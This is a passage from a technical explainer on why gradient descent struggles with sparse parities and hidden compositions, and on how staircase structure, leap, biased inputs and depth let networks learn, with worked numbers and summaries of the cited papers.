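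For three hidden inputs out of 50, the part of the gradient that depends on the target therefore has a typical length of at most $G/\sqrt{19{,}600}=G/140$. For six, the limit is about $G/4{,}000$. If the hidden set can be any subset of the 50 inputs, there are $2^{50}$ candidates and the limit is about $G$ divided by 34 million. For comparison, the 32-bit numbers that commonly store a network's weights have rounding errors of up to one part in 17 million.

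If the error in the gradient is larger than the part of the gradient that depends on the target, the first step leads to the same new weights for every candidate target, and the bound applies again at those weights. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the whole course of training is almost independent of the target unless the number of steps is exponential in $n$. The network's depth and width affect the bound only through $G$. A similar bound holds beyond parity, for smoothly distributed inputs and a target that applies a known periodic function, such as a cosine, to an unknown linear function of the inputs.

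All of this assumes that the target is random and that the network was designed without knowledge of it. The parity of all the inputs, by contrast, is a single known target, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network that reads its inputs in sequence can learn it.

### Counting statistical queries

The same calculation limits a much broader class of algorithms. A statistical query (SQ) learner chooses a function $q(x,y)$ with values between $-1$ and $1$, and receives a number within $\tau$ of the average $\mathbb{E}[q(x,y)]$, where $\tau$ is the tolerance. It never sees individual examples. The query $q=yx_3$, for instance, tests whether the third input is correlated with the label. The learner can do any amount of computation between queries and can base each query on earlier answers. Gradient descent on the expected loss fits this description after rescaling,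 because each entry of the gradient is an average over the data, so one step amounts to one query per weight.

Since $y$ is $\pm1$, any query has the form $q_0(x)+y\,q_1(x)$. The average of $q_0$ is the same for every target, so only $\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,q_1(x)]$ can help identify the hidden set $S$. By Bessel's inequality, the squares of these averages over all sets add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\tau^2$ sets have an average larger than $\tau$ in absolute value. For every other set, $\mathbb{E}[q_0]$ is a permissible answer, and a learner that receives it can rule out at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates.

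The number of queries $T$ must therefore be at least about $\tau^2\binom{n}{k}$. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) states this as $T/\tau^2\ge\Omega(n^k)$, where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". An average over $m$ examples has an error of about $1/\sqrt m$, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 examples per query. At that tolerance, finding six inputs out of 50 takes at least about 1,600 queries, which is few for a network that makes thousands at every step. Finding 20 inputs out of 100 takes at least about $5\times10^{16}$ queries, or 50 billion steps for a network that makes a million queries per step, one for each weight.

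### How networks learn small parities

Networks can learn a parity over a few inputs, which is consistent with the bound. Barak and colleagues trained two-layer networks, small transformers and a single unit with a wave-shaped activation on parities of two, three or four inputs out of 10, 20 or 30, using fresh examples at every step. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. This held for batch sizes from one to 1,024, except that the transformers and the narrowest two-layer networks needed batches of at least 16.

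The number of steps grew roughly as $n^{\alpha k}$ for a small constant $\alpha$, usually written $n^{O(k)}$. This is fairly close to the SQ limit, even though nothing in the networks' design favoured functions of only a few inputs. The earlier experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which failed at around 30 inputs, used random subsets of any size. A typical subset of 30 inputs has about 15 members, and there are 155 million subsets of that size, compared with 27,405 subsets of four.

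#### The Fourier gap

If a partly correct guess has no correlation with the label, it is not obvious where gradient descent gets its direction. Barak and colleagues explain this with a single ReLU unit whose $n$ weights all start at 1, trained with the loss $-y\hat y$, where $\hat y$ is the unit's output. The gradient on weight $w_i$ is

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\chi_S(x)\,x_i\,\mathbf 1\big(\textstyle\sum_j x_j\ge0\big)\Big],$$

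where the last factor is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If $x_i$ is one of the $k$ hidden inputs, it cancels against its copy in $\chi_S$, which leaves the average product of the on/off function with a parity of $k-1$ inputs. If $x_i$ is irrelevant, it joins the product and makes a parity of $k+1$ inputs.

A Fourier coefficient is the average product of a function with a parity. The on/off function depends on all the inputs, so it has small coefficients for very many parities, and these are smaller for parities of many inputs than for parities of few. When $k$ is even, its coefficient for $k-1$ inputs is $(n-k)/(k-1)$ times as large as its coefficient for $k+1$. For $n=51$ and $k=4$, the gradient's size is about 0.00115 on each hidden input's weight and 0.00007 on every other weight. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

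Noise can easily hide the gap. In this example, an average over $m$ examples has an error of about $0.7/\sqrt m$, so it takes about 380,000 examples to reduce the error to the size of the gap. In general, the hidden inputs can be recovered from roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples. A large enough batch reveals them in one step. With small batches, the noise partly cancels over many steps while the small, consistent push on the right weights adds up. The proof for ordinary two-layer networks needs batches of about $n^k$ examples and particular starting weights, so it does not explain the successful runs with a batch size of one.

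Barak and colleagues also analyse an idealised network for which they can prove convergence at any batch size. It multiplies $k$ linear functions, each of which reads its own block of $n/k$ inputs, including one hidden input. The gradient on a hidden input's weight is minus the product of the hidden inputs' weights in the other blocks. This is the product model again, except that each of these weights must also outgrow the combined effect of the irrelevant weights in its block. If all weights start at 1, it must grow to about $\sqrt{n/k}$. For $k\ge3$, ignoring constants, the fraction of training time that passes before accuracy exceeds 51 per cent is $1-(n/k)^{1-k/2}$, which is 99 per cent for four blocks of 100 inputs.

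Ordinary networks also make progress during the plateau. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any first-layer weight since the start of training, and found that it grew steadily while the loss and accuracy hardly changed. Some wide networks had no plateau. Their units computed $(w\cdot x)^k$, which expands to include a term for every product of $k$ inputs, so their outputs probably correlated with the label from the start.

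#### Why this is not blind search

The scaling alone does not rule out that noise moves the weights around until they happen to reach a solution, since trying sets at random would also take about $n^k$ attempts. But the probability that the starting weights are close to a correct solution shrinks exponentially with $n$, even when $k$ is small, so there is no reason to expect a random walk through weight space to finish in $n^{O(k)}$ steps.

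The finishing times also don't follow the distribution expected from a random search. Random guessing can succeed at any moment, so about 7,000 out of a million runs should finish within the first hundredth of the median time. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no such early successes. When they repeated training from the same starting weights with different random examples, the runs finished at similar times, whereas luck during training would have spread them out. For larger $n$, training time grew more steeply than the initial power law, which would not happen with random search over sets. This steeper growth is also a reason not to extrapolate the near-optimal scaling to large problems.

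Another experiment in the same paper shows that a network can learn parts together even when none is useful alone. When the layers of a deeper network were trained one at a time, each to predict the label as well as it could, accuracy never rose above chance. Training all the layers together gave nearly perfect accuracy. The Fourier gap explains how a weak signal can reach a part before that part noticeably lowers the loss, but the experiment does not establish that every layer received its signal this way.

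#### Trading width, data, time and luck

In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) study sparse parity with a fixed data set, which the network can go through many times. They interpret the SQ bound as a trade-off between four resources: the network's width, the number of examples, the number of training steps, and luck in the random choices. More of one can make up for a shortage of another. In their theory and experiments, wider networks learned from fewer examples, and so did networks whose units each started with connections to only a few inputs.

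Suppose a network has sparse connections, with each unit initially connected to ten random inputs out of 50. The chance that a unit's ten inputs include all three relevant ones is $\binom{10}{3}/\binom{50}{3}$, or about one in 163, so a layer of 1,000 units would contain about six such units. Each of them has only seven irrelevant inputs instead of 47, so it should need less data to learn the pattern. With six relevant inputs, the chance drops to about one in 76,000.

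Edelman and colleagues describe this as parallel search. That is consistent with the evidence against blind search, because only the starting weights are random, and a unit with a lucky start still has to learn by gradient descent. Width also affects the amount of data needed and the training time differently. With unlimited fresh examples, Barak and colleagues found that the number of steps stopped falling once the network was wide enough, whereas in a true parallel search, doubling the number of searchers would keep halving the time.

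Barak and colleagues found that networks could still learn parities from far fewer than $n^k$ examples by training on them repeatedly. The networks first memorised the examples and only much later, often abruptly, became accurate on new ones, a pattern known as grokking. Repetition therefore reduces the number of examples needed, but a network may have to keep training long after its training error reaches zero.

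### Chains of look-ups with hidden links

Parity is an extreme case, because every wrong guess is exactly uncorrelated with the label. In the $k$-fold composition task of Wang and colleagues, partly correct guesses do score above chance, but the advantage shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The task is to compute

$$f_\pi(\sigma,x)=\sigma_k\big(\pi_k(\cdots\sigma_1(\pi_1(x))\cdots)\big),$$

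where $x$ is one of $N$ items, the $\sigma_j$ are the visible permutations, which are random and new in each example, and the $\pi_j$ are the hidden ones, which stay the same throughout. A transformer with about $\log_2k$ layers can represent the computation, but the learner has to infer the hidden permutations from the final answers.

Suppose a learner guesses a permutation for each hidden step, and its guess for step $j$ agrees with the truth on a fraction $a_j$ of the items. To see how often the final answers agree, follow the true chain and the guessed chain side by side. Let $p_j$ be the probability that they hold the same item after step $j$, with $p_0=1$. If they held the same item before this step, they still do with probability $a_j$. If they held different items, the guess may bring them back together by accident. The visible permutations are random, so every pair of different items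 is equally likely at this point, and the probability of an accidental match is $(1-a_j)/(N-1)$. This gives

$$p_j=a_j\,p_{j-1}+\frac{1-a_j}{N-1}\,(1-p_{j-1}).$$

Two unrelated chains would agree with probability $1/N$. Subtracting this from both sides and simplifying gives

$$p_j-\frac1N=c_j\Big(p_{j-1}-\frac1N\Big),\qquad c_j=\frac{Na_j-1}{N-1}.$$

So $c_j$ is 1 for a perfect guess and 0 for one that gets a single item right, which is the average for a random permutation. After all $k$ steps, the agreement above chance is

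$$p_k-\frac1N=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\,c_1c_2\cdots c_k ,$$

which matches the formula that Wang and colleagues derive with matrices. The table shows what this means for ten items and five hidden steps.

| Quality of the five guesses | Agreement above chance |
|---|---|
| All correct | 0.9 |
| Four correct, one with $c_j=0.5$ | 0.45 |
| All with $c_j=0.5$ | 0.028 |
| Four correct, one with $c_j=0$ | 0 |
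| All random (typical size) | 0.000015 |

With ten items, $c_j=0.5$ corresponds to 5.5 matching items, so it can only be an average over several guesses. With eleven items, six matches give exactly 0.5, and the third row becomes 0.0284.

Getting four of the five permutations exactly right does not improve the agreement if the fifth is no better than chance. Improving one guess from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.45 to the agreement when the other four are correct, but only 0.028 when they are at 0.5. Starting from random guesses, a learner would need about 390 million examples just to reduce the sampling error to the size of the typical signal. Each permutation added to the composition makes the signal nine times smaller and the number of examples needed 81 times larger.

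This calculation covers only a learner that guesses permutations and compares answers. Wang and colleagues prove that any SQ learner needs either $N^{\Omega(k)}$ queries or a tolerance as small as $N^{-\Omega(k)}$ to get its error rate below a certain constant. They construct a large family of composition functions in which any two members differ in at least half of the hidden steps, and in those steps the two members' permutations agree on only a few items. The formula above shows that any two members are then almost uncorrelated, so each query can rule out only a limited number of them, much as with parity.

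The data again contain far more information than such a learner can use efficiently. Ten items and five steps allow about $6\times10^{32}$ possible functions, but each answer can carry up to 3.3 bits, so in principle a few dozen examples could identify the right one. In general, about $kN\log N$ examples suffice if computation is unlimited.

Wang and colleagues describe the link between their theorem and actual gradient descent as heuristic. The SQ model allows the errors in the answers to be as unhelpful as possible, while sampling errors in training are random. In one of their experiments, a standard transformer failed to learn the four-fold task when trained on it alone, but succeeded when the training data also contained shorter chains. The success shows that the network was large enough for the task, but the experiment cannot establish that the lower bound caused the failure.

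### Ways around the bounds

These lower bounds do not make parity hard for every algorithm. With the inputs and label written as 0 or 1, each noiseless example is a linear equation, $y=s_1x_1+\dots+s_nx_n$ modulo 2, where $s_i$ is 1 if input $i$ belongs to the hidden set. Gaussian elimination can solve these equations and find the set from slightly more than $n$ examples in about $n^3$ operations. For 50 inputs, that is about 125,000 operations, regardless of the size of the hidden set. The method works because it combines individual examples exactly, which an SQ learner cannot do.

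Gaussian elimination fails when some labels are wrong. If 10 per cent are flipped, a set of 500 equations has no errors only about once in $10^{23}$ draws. Barak and colleagues note that, even with very little noise, finding a sparse parity is believed to take $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps by any method, and several cryptographic schemes depend on similar assumptions. In their experiments, gradient descent still learned small parities when a constant fraction of the labels was wrong. Gradient descent averages over examples, which discards the exact relations between them but makes learning much less sensitive to errors.

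SGD can also use individual examples, because it can compute a gradient from one example instead of averaging over the data. In *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), Abbe and Sandon use this to construct a network whose weights serve as a computer's memory. Each update writes information about one example into the weights, and the network is designed so that successive updates carry out a chosen algorithm. SGD can therefore imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination for parity, from starting weights that don't depend on the hidden set.

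The construction tolerates errors of at most $1/(n^2t)$ per weight per step in a run of $t$ steps. It also stops working when each gradient averages over a large enough batch, because training then becomes SQ learning again. Abbe and Sandon see no practical reason to train networks this way when the algorithm could be run directly.

#### Using the same example twice

Ordinary training usually goes through the data several times, which is a milder way to get more out of each example. *Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version of SGD that takes two gradient steps in a row on each example. The first step moves the weights along the example's input vector by an amount that depends on its label. The network's response to the same example then depends on the label too, so the second gradient is a nonlinear function of the label. With the paper's loss, a single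 pass uses only the label multiplied by some function of the input.

Taking two steps per example makes a large difference when the label is the product $x_1x_2x_3$ of three inputs drawn from a bell curve. The label has no correlation with any one input, and single-pass SGD needs on the order of $d^2$ steps for $d$ inputs. But the squared label tends to be larger when $x_1$ is far from zero, whatever its sign, and $\mathbb{E}[y^2(x_1^2-1)]=2$. The same holds for $x_2$ and $x_3$, so the label's size gives information about each of the three inputs separately. With two steps per example, the network learned all three directions in about $d\log d$ steps. For $d=1{,}000$, ignoring constants, that is about 7,000 steps instead of a million.

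The clue disappears if the label is only the sign of the product. The square of a $\pm1$ label $y$ is always 1, and any function of $y$ can be written as $a+by$, so applying a nonlinear function to the label provides nothing new. Arnaboldi and colleagues show that their two-step method does not learn this three-input parity in nearly linear time. Reusing data can therefore reveal parts that looked useless in a single pass, but only if the label contains some information about them.

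#### Less random inputs

A parity also becomes correlated with its individual inputs when those inputs are not evenly balanced. Suppose each input is $+1$ three quarters of the time, giving it a mean of 0.5. For a parity of six inputs, each hidden input then has a covariance with the label of $0.5^5-0.5^7\approx0.023$, while every irrelevant input has none. About 20,000 examples are enough to pick out the six hidden inputs from 50 by measuring each input's covariance with the label separately. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently when the input distribution is favourable, and they chose uniform inputs to make the problem hard.

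It is unclear how much of this difficulty occurs in practice. Natural data are rarely uniform, and natural tasks are not drawn at random from a family of uncorrelated functions. But Edelman and colleagues found sparse parity a useful stand-in for real problems in which a network must pick out a few individual inputs. Barak and colleagues leave open to what extent tasks such as language processing and program synthesis contain subtasks that require the same kind of search.

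## Targets in which partial solutions are rewarded

A network that failed to learn a product of ten inputs on its own learned it once the label also included the shorter products $x_1$, $x_1x_2$ and so on. Abbe and colleagues named such targets staircase functions because each product is one input longer than the last.

Their general condition is that for every product of two or more inputs in the target, the target also contains a product of all but one of those inputs. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) relaxes this, requiring only that the products can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new input. The target $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ meets the relaxed condition because the single terms introduce all four inputs before the product of four, but it fails the original condition because it has no product of three inputs.

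### The leap of a target

Many targets fall between a full staircase and a bare product. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure where a target lies by its leap, the largest number of new inputs that a learner must discover at once. If $S_1,\dots,S_m$ are the sets of inputs in the target's products, then

$$\text{Leap}=\min_{\text{orders}}\;\max_i\;\big|\,S_i\setminus(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\,\big| ,$$

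where the minimum is over all ways of ordering the sets. For $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$, starting with $x_1$ leaves two new inputs for the next term, so the largest jump is two. Starting with $x_1x_2x_3$ would mean a jump of three. The best order counts, so the leap is 2.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary network with $d$ inputs, only a fixed few of which matter, learns such a target in about $d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps of SGD. Each step uses one fresh example, so this is also the number of examples. A step has to update $d$ weights for every unit, so for a network of fixed size the total time is about $d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$. For $d=100$, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

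| Target | New inputs in each term | Leap | Steps, or examples | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1, then 2 | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1, then 1, then 1 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

The last two rows are equal only because the formula ignores logarithms. The differences grow quickly for longer products. A product of six inputs alone should take $10^{10}$ steps. Adding the product of the first three to the label reduces this to $10^4$, and adding the whole staircase reduces it to $10^2$.

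### How one input makes the next one visible

These numbers follow from how gradient descent updates a hidden unit with a smooth activation $\sigma$ and weights $u_1,u_2,u_3$ on the three relevant inputs. While the network's output is still small, gradient descent changes $u_i$ at a rate proportional to $\mathbb{E}[\,y\,x_i\,\sigma'(u\cdot x)]$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation.

Training on the staircase begins as in the two-bit example. Only $x_1$ correlates with the label, so $u_1$ grows first. The slope then varies with $x_1$, which gives $u_2$ a signal. Multiplying the term $x_1x_2x_3$ by $x_3$ leaves $x_1x_2$, which correlates with the slope once the slope varies with $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, so $u_3$ then starts to grow.

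The next table gives the largest push that each weight receives from the terms containing its input, with all constants set to 1. An irrelevant input appears in no term, so its weight receives no such push.

| Target | Push on $u_1$ | Push on $u_2$ | Push on $u_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | $u_2u_3$ | $u_1u_3$ | $u_1u_2$ |
| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ | $1$ | $u_1u_3$ | $u_1u_2$ |
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | $1$ | $u_1$ | $u_1u_2$ |

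In the last row, weights that start at exactly zero still grow, following $u_1=t$, $u_2=t^2/2$ and $u_3=t^4/8$. At $t=0.5$ they are 0.5, 0.125 and about 0.008. In the middle row, $u_1$ grows, but $u_2$ and $u_3$ can each grow only when the other is nonzero, so if both start at zero they stay there. Starting weights are typically about $1/\sqrt d$, which approaches zero as $d$ grows. *The merged-staircase property* builds on the middle row's behavior at zero to prove that targets of that kind cannot be learned with a number of examples proportional to $d$.

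With a finite number of inputs, the middle and top rows behave like the product model with two and three parts. For $d=100$, the starting weights are about 0.1. Once $u_1$ is near 1, $u_2$ and $u_3$ grow exponentially and reach full size in about 2.3 units of time. In the bare product, the growth of each weight depends on the other two, and reaching full size takes about 9 units.

Noise accounts for the rest of the training time. For a jump of $D\ge3$ inputs from starting weights of $1/\sqrt d$, the product model gives an escape time of about $d^{D/2-1}$, so $T$ steps of size $\eta$ must satisfy $\eta T\approx d^{D/2-1}$. Each step uses a single example, and the resulting errors accumulate like a random walk, reaching about $\eta\sqrt T$. This noise must stay smaller than the starting weights or it will overwhelm the signal before the signal grows, so $\eta\sqrt T$ can be at most about $d^{-1/2}$.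 At that limit, dividing the first condition by the second and squaring gives $T\approx d^{D-1}$. For three inputs out of 100, the step size is about 0.001 and training takes about 10,000 steps. Abbe and colleagues use this argument as the intuition for their proof.

### Why the loss falls in steps

The loss hardly changes while the weights on a new group of inputs are small. When they become large, the output layer can quickly fit every term that uses those inputs, and the loss drops. For $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$, the loss starts at 1, falls to $\tfrac12$ when the network has learned $x_1$, and stays there until the weights on $x_2$ and $x_3$ become large. On that plateau the network is close to a saddle point, because it has fitted everything it can without $x_2$ and $x_3$. If a target has several large jumps, the network moves from one saddle point to the next.

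Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 300 hidden units on 100 inputs, with this target:

$$x_1+x_1\cdots x_5+x_1\cdots x_9+x_1\cdots x_{14}.$$

The first term took roughly $d$ steps. The next two terms each added four inputs and took about $d^3$ steps, and the last added five and took about $d^4$ steps, or 100 million. By the same formula, a target consisting only of the product of all 14 inputs would take $10^{26}$ steps. In five-layer networks trained on a leap-3 target, the plateaus became more pronounced as the number of inputs rose from 50 to 400.

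Training on staircases with a leap of 1 doesn't produce long plateaus of this kind. In one run with 50 inputs, a two-layer network found all three relevant inputs of $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ in under 5,000 steps without stopping at a saddle point. The network still learns the terms in order. *The merged-staircase property* reports that on a four-step staircase over 100 inputs, SGD learned the products from shortest to longest.

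### What has a proof

The conjecture as a whole is unproven, but *The merged-staircase property* nearly settles the case of leap 1 for inputs of $\pm1$. It shows that a two-layer network, trained in a particular scaling with fresh examples, can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to $d$ only if the leap is 1, and that almost every target with a leap of 1 can be learned this way. The proof assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other. For general targets, it also uses an artificial activation, a polynomial of degree $2^{8P}$ for $P$ relevant inputs, but for the plain staircase most smooth activations suffice.

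"Almost every" excludes targets with certain symmetries, such as $x_1+x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_4$. Swapping $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_4$ leaves this target unchanged, so in the limit of many inputs every unit ends up with equal weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$. The network must then give $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$ the same coefficient, although only $x_1x_3$ is in the target. Giving the target's terms slightly different coefficients would break the symmetry.

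For larger leaps, Abbe and colleagues prove the $d^{\text{leap}-1}$ step count for inputs drawn from a normal distribution. They again train a two-layer network one layer at a time, and cap the size of the weights. The targets in their main theorem are sums of products, each containing the one before. Their analysis gives the number of steps for each separate leap only when the leaps increase in size and the step size changes between them, but the networks in their experiments learned with a constant step size.

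They also prove a lower bound for learners that can query only the average product of the label and a function of the input, up to some error. These learners need on the order of $d^{\text{leap}}$ queries for $\pm1$ inputs, which matches the conjectured total time, but for Gaussian inputs they can only prove a bound of $d^{\text{leap}/2}$. Neither bound strictly applies to SGD, because SGD uses individual examples.

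Arnaboldi and colleagues show that access to individual examples matters, because taking two gradient steps on each one removes most of the penalty for a large leap. They prove that a single unit can then learn the relevant direction from about $d\log^2d$ examples whenever the label is a polynomial in one unknown direction of the input, whatever its leap. Even when a target remains hard for this method, the network can sometimes learn some directions after it has found others, so the staircase mechanism still applies in a broader form.

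The leap also measures only how hard it is to find the relevant inputs, and fitting the function on those inputs may be hard too. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a label that contains each of $P$ relevant inputs as a separate term, plus a parity over a subset of them. The leap is 1 because the network can find the inputs quickly from the separate terms, but if $P$ is large, it must still learn a long parity. Their experiments with bell-curve inputs showed a milder case. A two-layer network quickly found the three inputs of a short staircase but struggled to fit the products, while a five-layer network did better.

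Gradient descent on ordinary networks seems to require the lowest steps of the staircase, even when another algorithm could start from the top. Suppose the target lacks its lowest steps, but its top step is the product of all $n$ inputs. Since that product is known to be present, a statistical query algorithm can start there and remove one input at a time, testing at most $n$ candidates at each stage. Abbe and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that gradient descent on ordinary networks cannot learn such a target when both the missing and the remaining parts of the staircase are long.

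### Signal that comes from the inputs

A target can have a large leap for one distribution of inputs and a small one for another. The unbalanced bits that make a parity correlate with its individual inputs are one example. If each input of the bare product $x_1x_2x_3$ has a mean of 0.5, writing $x_i=0.5+z_i$, where $z_i$ has mean zero, and multiplying out gives

$$x_1x_2x_3=0.125+0.25\,(z_1+z_2+z_3)+0.5\,(z_1z_2+z_1z_3+z_2z_3)+z_1z_2z_3 .$$

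The terms are uncorrelated with one another, so this is a staircase in the shifted inputs. The single terms together account for 14 per cent of the label's variance, the pairs together for 43 per cent, and the triple for the remaining 43 per cent.

Daniely and Malach (2020) proved that networks can learn parities under a modified input distribution that creates correlations of this kind. *The merged-staircase property* notes that their analysis follows the exact gradient, as if the learner had unlimited examples. With finite data, the inputs must be biased enough for the correlations to be detectable. For a parity of six inputs, lowering the inputs' mean from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces each input's covariance with the label from about 0.023 to about 0.00001, which a learner would need around ten billion examples to detect.

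Dependence between hidden causes of the input can have the same effect. In *Sliding Down the Stairs*, Bardone and Goldt (2024) study a network that must distinguish noise from inputs with added structure. One part of this structure is extra variance along a direction $u$, scaled by a random hidden number $\lambda$. Another lies along a direction $v$ and depends on a hidden sign $\nu$. They rescale the inputs so that the variance along $v$ matches that of the noise, so only higher-order statistics, involving four input values at a time, can reveal $v$.

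If $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are independent, a single unit trained by SGD with small steps needs on the order of $d^3$ examples to find $v$. If they are positively correlated, about $d\log^2d$ examples are enough to find both directions. For $d=128$, ignoring constants, that is about 3,000 examples instead of two million. Similarly, two-layer networks with 128 inputs began to use the higher-order structure after roughly 10,000 steps when the hidden variables were correlated, and after roughly a million when they were not.

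Correlation helps because the unit's overlap with the easy direction $u$ then increases its overlap with the hard direction $v$. Let $\alpha_u$ and $\alpha_v$ be these overlaps, both about $1/\sqrt d$ at the start. Without correlation, gradient descent changes $\alpha_v$ at a rate proportional to $\alpha_v^3$. Correlation adds a term proportional to $\alpha_u$, which at the start is larger by a factor of about $d$. The hidden values themselves have to vary together for this to happen, and making $u$ and $v$ point in similar directions does not have the same effect.

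### Deep hierarchies

All of these targets combine a few raw inputs. In a deeper hierarchy, a network has to build intermediate quantities from the inputs, further quantities from those, and so on up to the label. Its lower layers need a training signal while the upper layers are still untrained, when the network can do little more than a shallow one.

In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (2019), Malach and Shalev-Shwartz examined this with fractals, shapes that repeat the same construction at finer and finer scales. As summarized in *The staircase property*, they conjectured that gradient-based training of a deep network fails on a target that shallow networks approximate poorly. Malach and colleagues later proved a version of this under technical assumptions, in which training can succeed only if a three-layer network can approximate the target slightly better than a trivial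 guess.

The Cantor set shows that the distribution of examples can determine whether partial solutions are rewarded. To construct it, remove the middle third of a line, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and repeat. Suppose a network must decide whether a point survives ten rounds, and half of all examples do. If half of the removed points come from the first gap, a shallow network that checks only for that gap is right 75 per cent of the time, and a deeper one can improve on it. If every removed point comes from the 512 gaps of the last round, checking the larger gaps is no better than guessing. A deep network can represent the target in both cases, but a first approximation improves accuracy only in the first. Partial solutions also help with the ten-step staircase, where $x_1$ alone explains a tenth of the variance, but not with the bare product of ten inputs.

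#### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta and colleagues (2024) proposed a model of hierarchical data in which the size of this early signal can be calculated. Each of $n_c$ classes has $m$ alternative expansions into a group of $s$ symbols. Each of those symbols has $m$ alternative expansions into $s$ lower-level symbols, and so on for $L$ levels, so the input has $s^L$ symbols. The expansion rules are chosen at random and then fixed. Alternative expansions of the same symbol work as synonyms, and no two parents share an expansion.

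A low-level group at a given position is slightly more common in some classes than in others, because the random rules are never perfectly balanced. To measure this, take the frequencies of all groups at that position within one class, subtract their frequencies over all classes, and add up the squared differences. Each level of the hierarchy mixes $m$ alternatives and reduces this sum by a factor of about $m$, so after $L$ levels it is about $m^{-L}$. With $P$ examples there are $P/n_c$ per class, and sampling error contributes about $n_c/P$. The signal rises above the error at

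$$P^*\approx n_c\,m^L .$$

With eight classes, four synonyms, groups of two and four levels, each input has 16 symbols. There are 8.6 billion possible inputs, but $P^*$ is about 2,000. In experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues, deep convolutional networks learned the task with about $P^*$ examples.

Synonyms have the same relationship to the class. A learner can therefore group together whatever predicts the same classes and replace each group with its parent symbol, which leaves a hierarchy with one level fewer and a stronger signal. The number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the number of levels $L$, but only as a power of the input's length, because the length is $s^L$. In this example it is eight times the square of the length. The result depends on the rules being random, because rules balanced so that no low-level group correlated with the class would remove the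 signal, much as in a parity function.

#### Upper layers that correct lower ones

A lower layer that learns from an early correlation usually learns something slightly wrong. Suppose the intermediate quantity is $s=2x_1+x_2+x_3$, with inputs of $\pm1$, and the label is $s+0.1s^3$. Multiplied out, the label is

$$4x_1+2.6x_2+2.6x_3+1.2x_1x_2x_3 .$$

A linear lower layer trained to predict the label by itself learns the weights 4, 2.6 and 2.6. The first is about 1.5 times the others, when it should be twice as large. Once an upper layer turns the lower layer's output $u$ into $u+0.1u^3$, these weights are too large, and only the weights 2, 1 and 1 give zero loss. Because $u+0.1u^3$ always increases with $u$, small enough steps along the full gradient move the weights steadily closer to 2, 1 and 1.

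Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) named this effect backward feature correction. They proved that certain deep networks, with all layers trained together by SGD, can learn a class of hierarchical targets that shallower networks and fixed-feature methods provably fail to learn. The proof covers networks with quadratic activations. Abbe and colleagues point out that it covers depths of at most about $\log\log n$ for $n$ inputs, which is four layers for 65,536 inputs with base-2 logarithms and no constants. The 2021 staircase theorem allows much longer products, but it applies to networks with sparse random connections that are trained layer by layer.

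#### Three-layer networks since 2025

Earlier proofs for three-layer networks often left the bottom layer at its random starting values. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, train the bottom layer too. Their target first reduces $d$ Gaussian inputs to $d^{\epsilon}$ linear features, with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. It then applies a polynomial of degree $k$ to each feature, adds the results into a single number $h$, and outputs $g(h)$. They prove that a three-layer network can learn the linear features from about $d^{1+\epsilon}$ examples, then $h$ from about $d^{k\epsilon}$, and finally $g$ from very few.

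For example, let $d=10{,}000$, $\epsilon=\tfrac12$, $k=3$ and $g=\tanh$. There are then 100 linear features, and the two main stages each take about a million examples, ignoring constants. A method with fixed features needs about 100 million examples to do better than guessing when the polynomial has a quadratic part. A two-layer network can find the linear features from a million examples and fit a cubic approximation to the target. According to the paper's informal argument, the network then needs about $10^{12}$ examples to improve further, because it cannot form $h$ as a separate quantity.

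The theorem requires each part to be useful early. The final output must correlate with $h$, and the polynomial must have a quadratic part, which lets the linear features show up in the label. These conditions fail if the label is the sign of a product of three such quantities, $h_1h_2h_3$. The theorem therefore shows a large benefit from depth only for targets that reward partial solutions.

Unlike ordinary training, the procedure also trains one layer at a time on fresh data and updates the middle layer in a single large, rescaled step. In simulations, three-layer networks trained in the ordinary way, with all layers at once, appeared to learn by the same mechanism. For deeper targets, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues prove only that a network can learn the next level if the levels below it have already been learned perfectly. Their proof doesn't cover the main difficulty, which is learning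 the lower levels while the upper ones are missing.

*Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar three-layer model, again in stages, but replaces gradient descent with spectral estimators, which extract directions from matrices computed from the data. Its argument that three layers need fewer examples than two depends on a conjecture.

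### Whether natural data has this structure

These results explain success by assuming that the target rewards partial solutions. One objection is that they don't explain why real tasks would do so, since the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. Compositional structure alone is not enough, because by the theorem of Danhofer and colleagues every efficiently computable function has it, including parity, which gradient descent struggles to learn.

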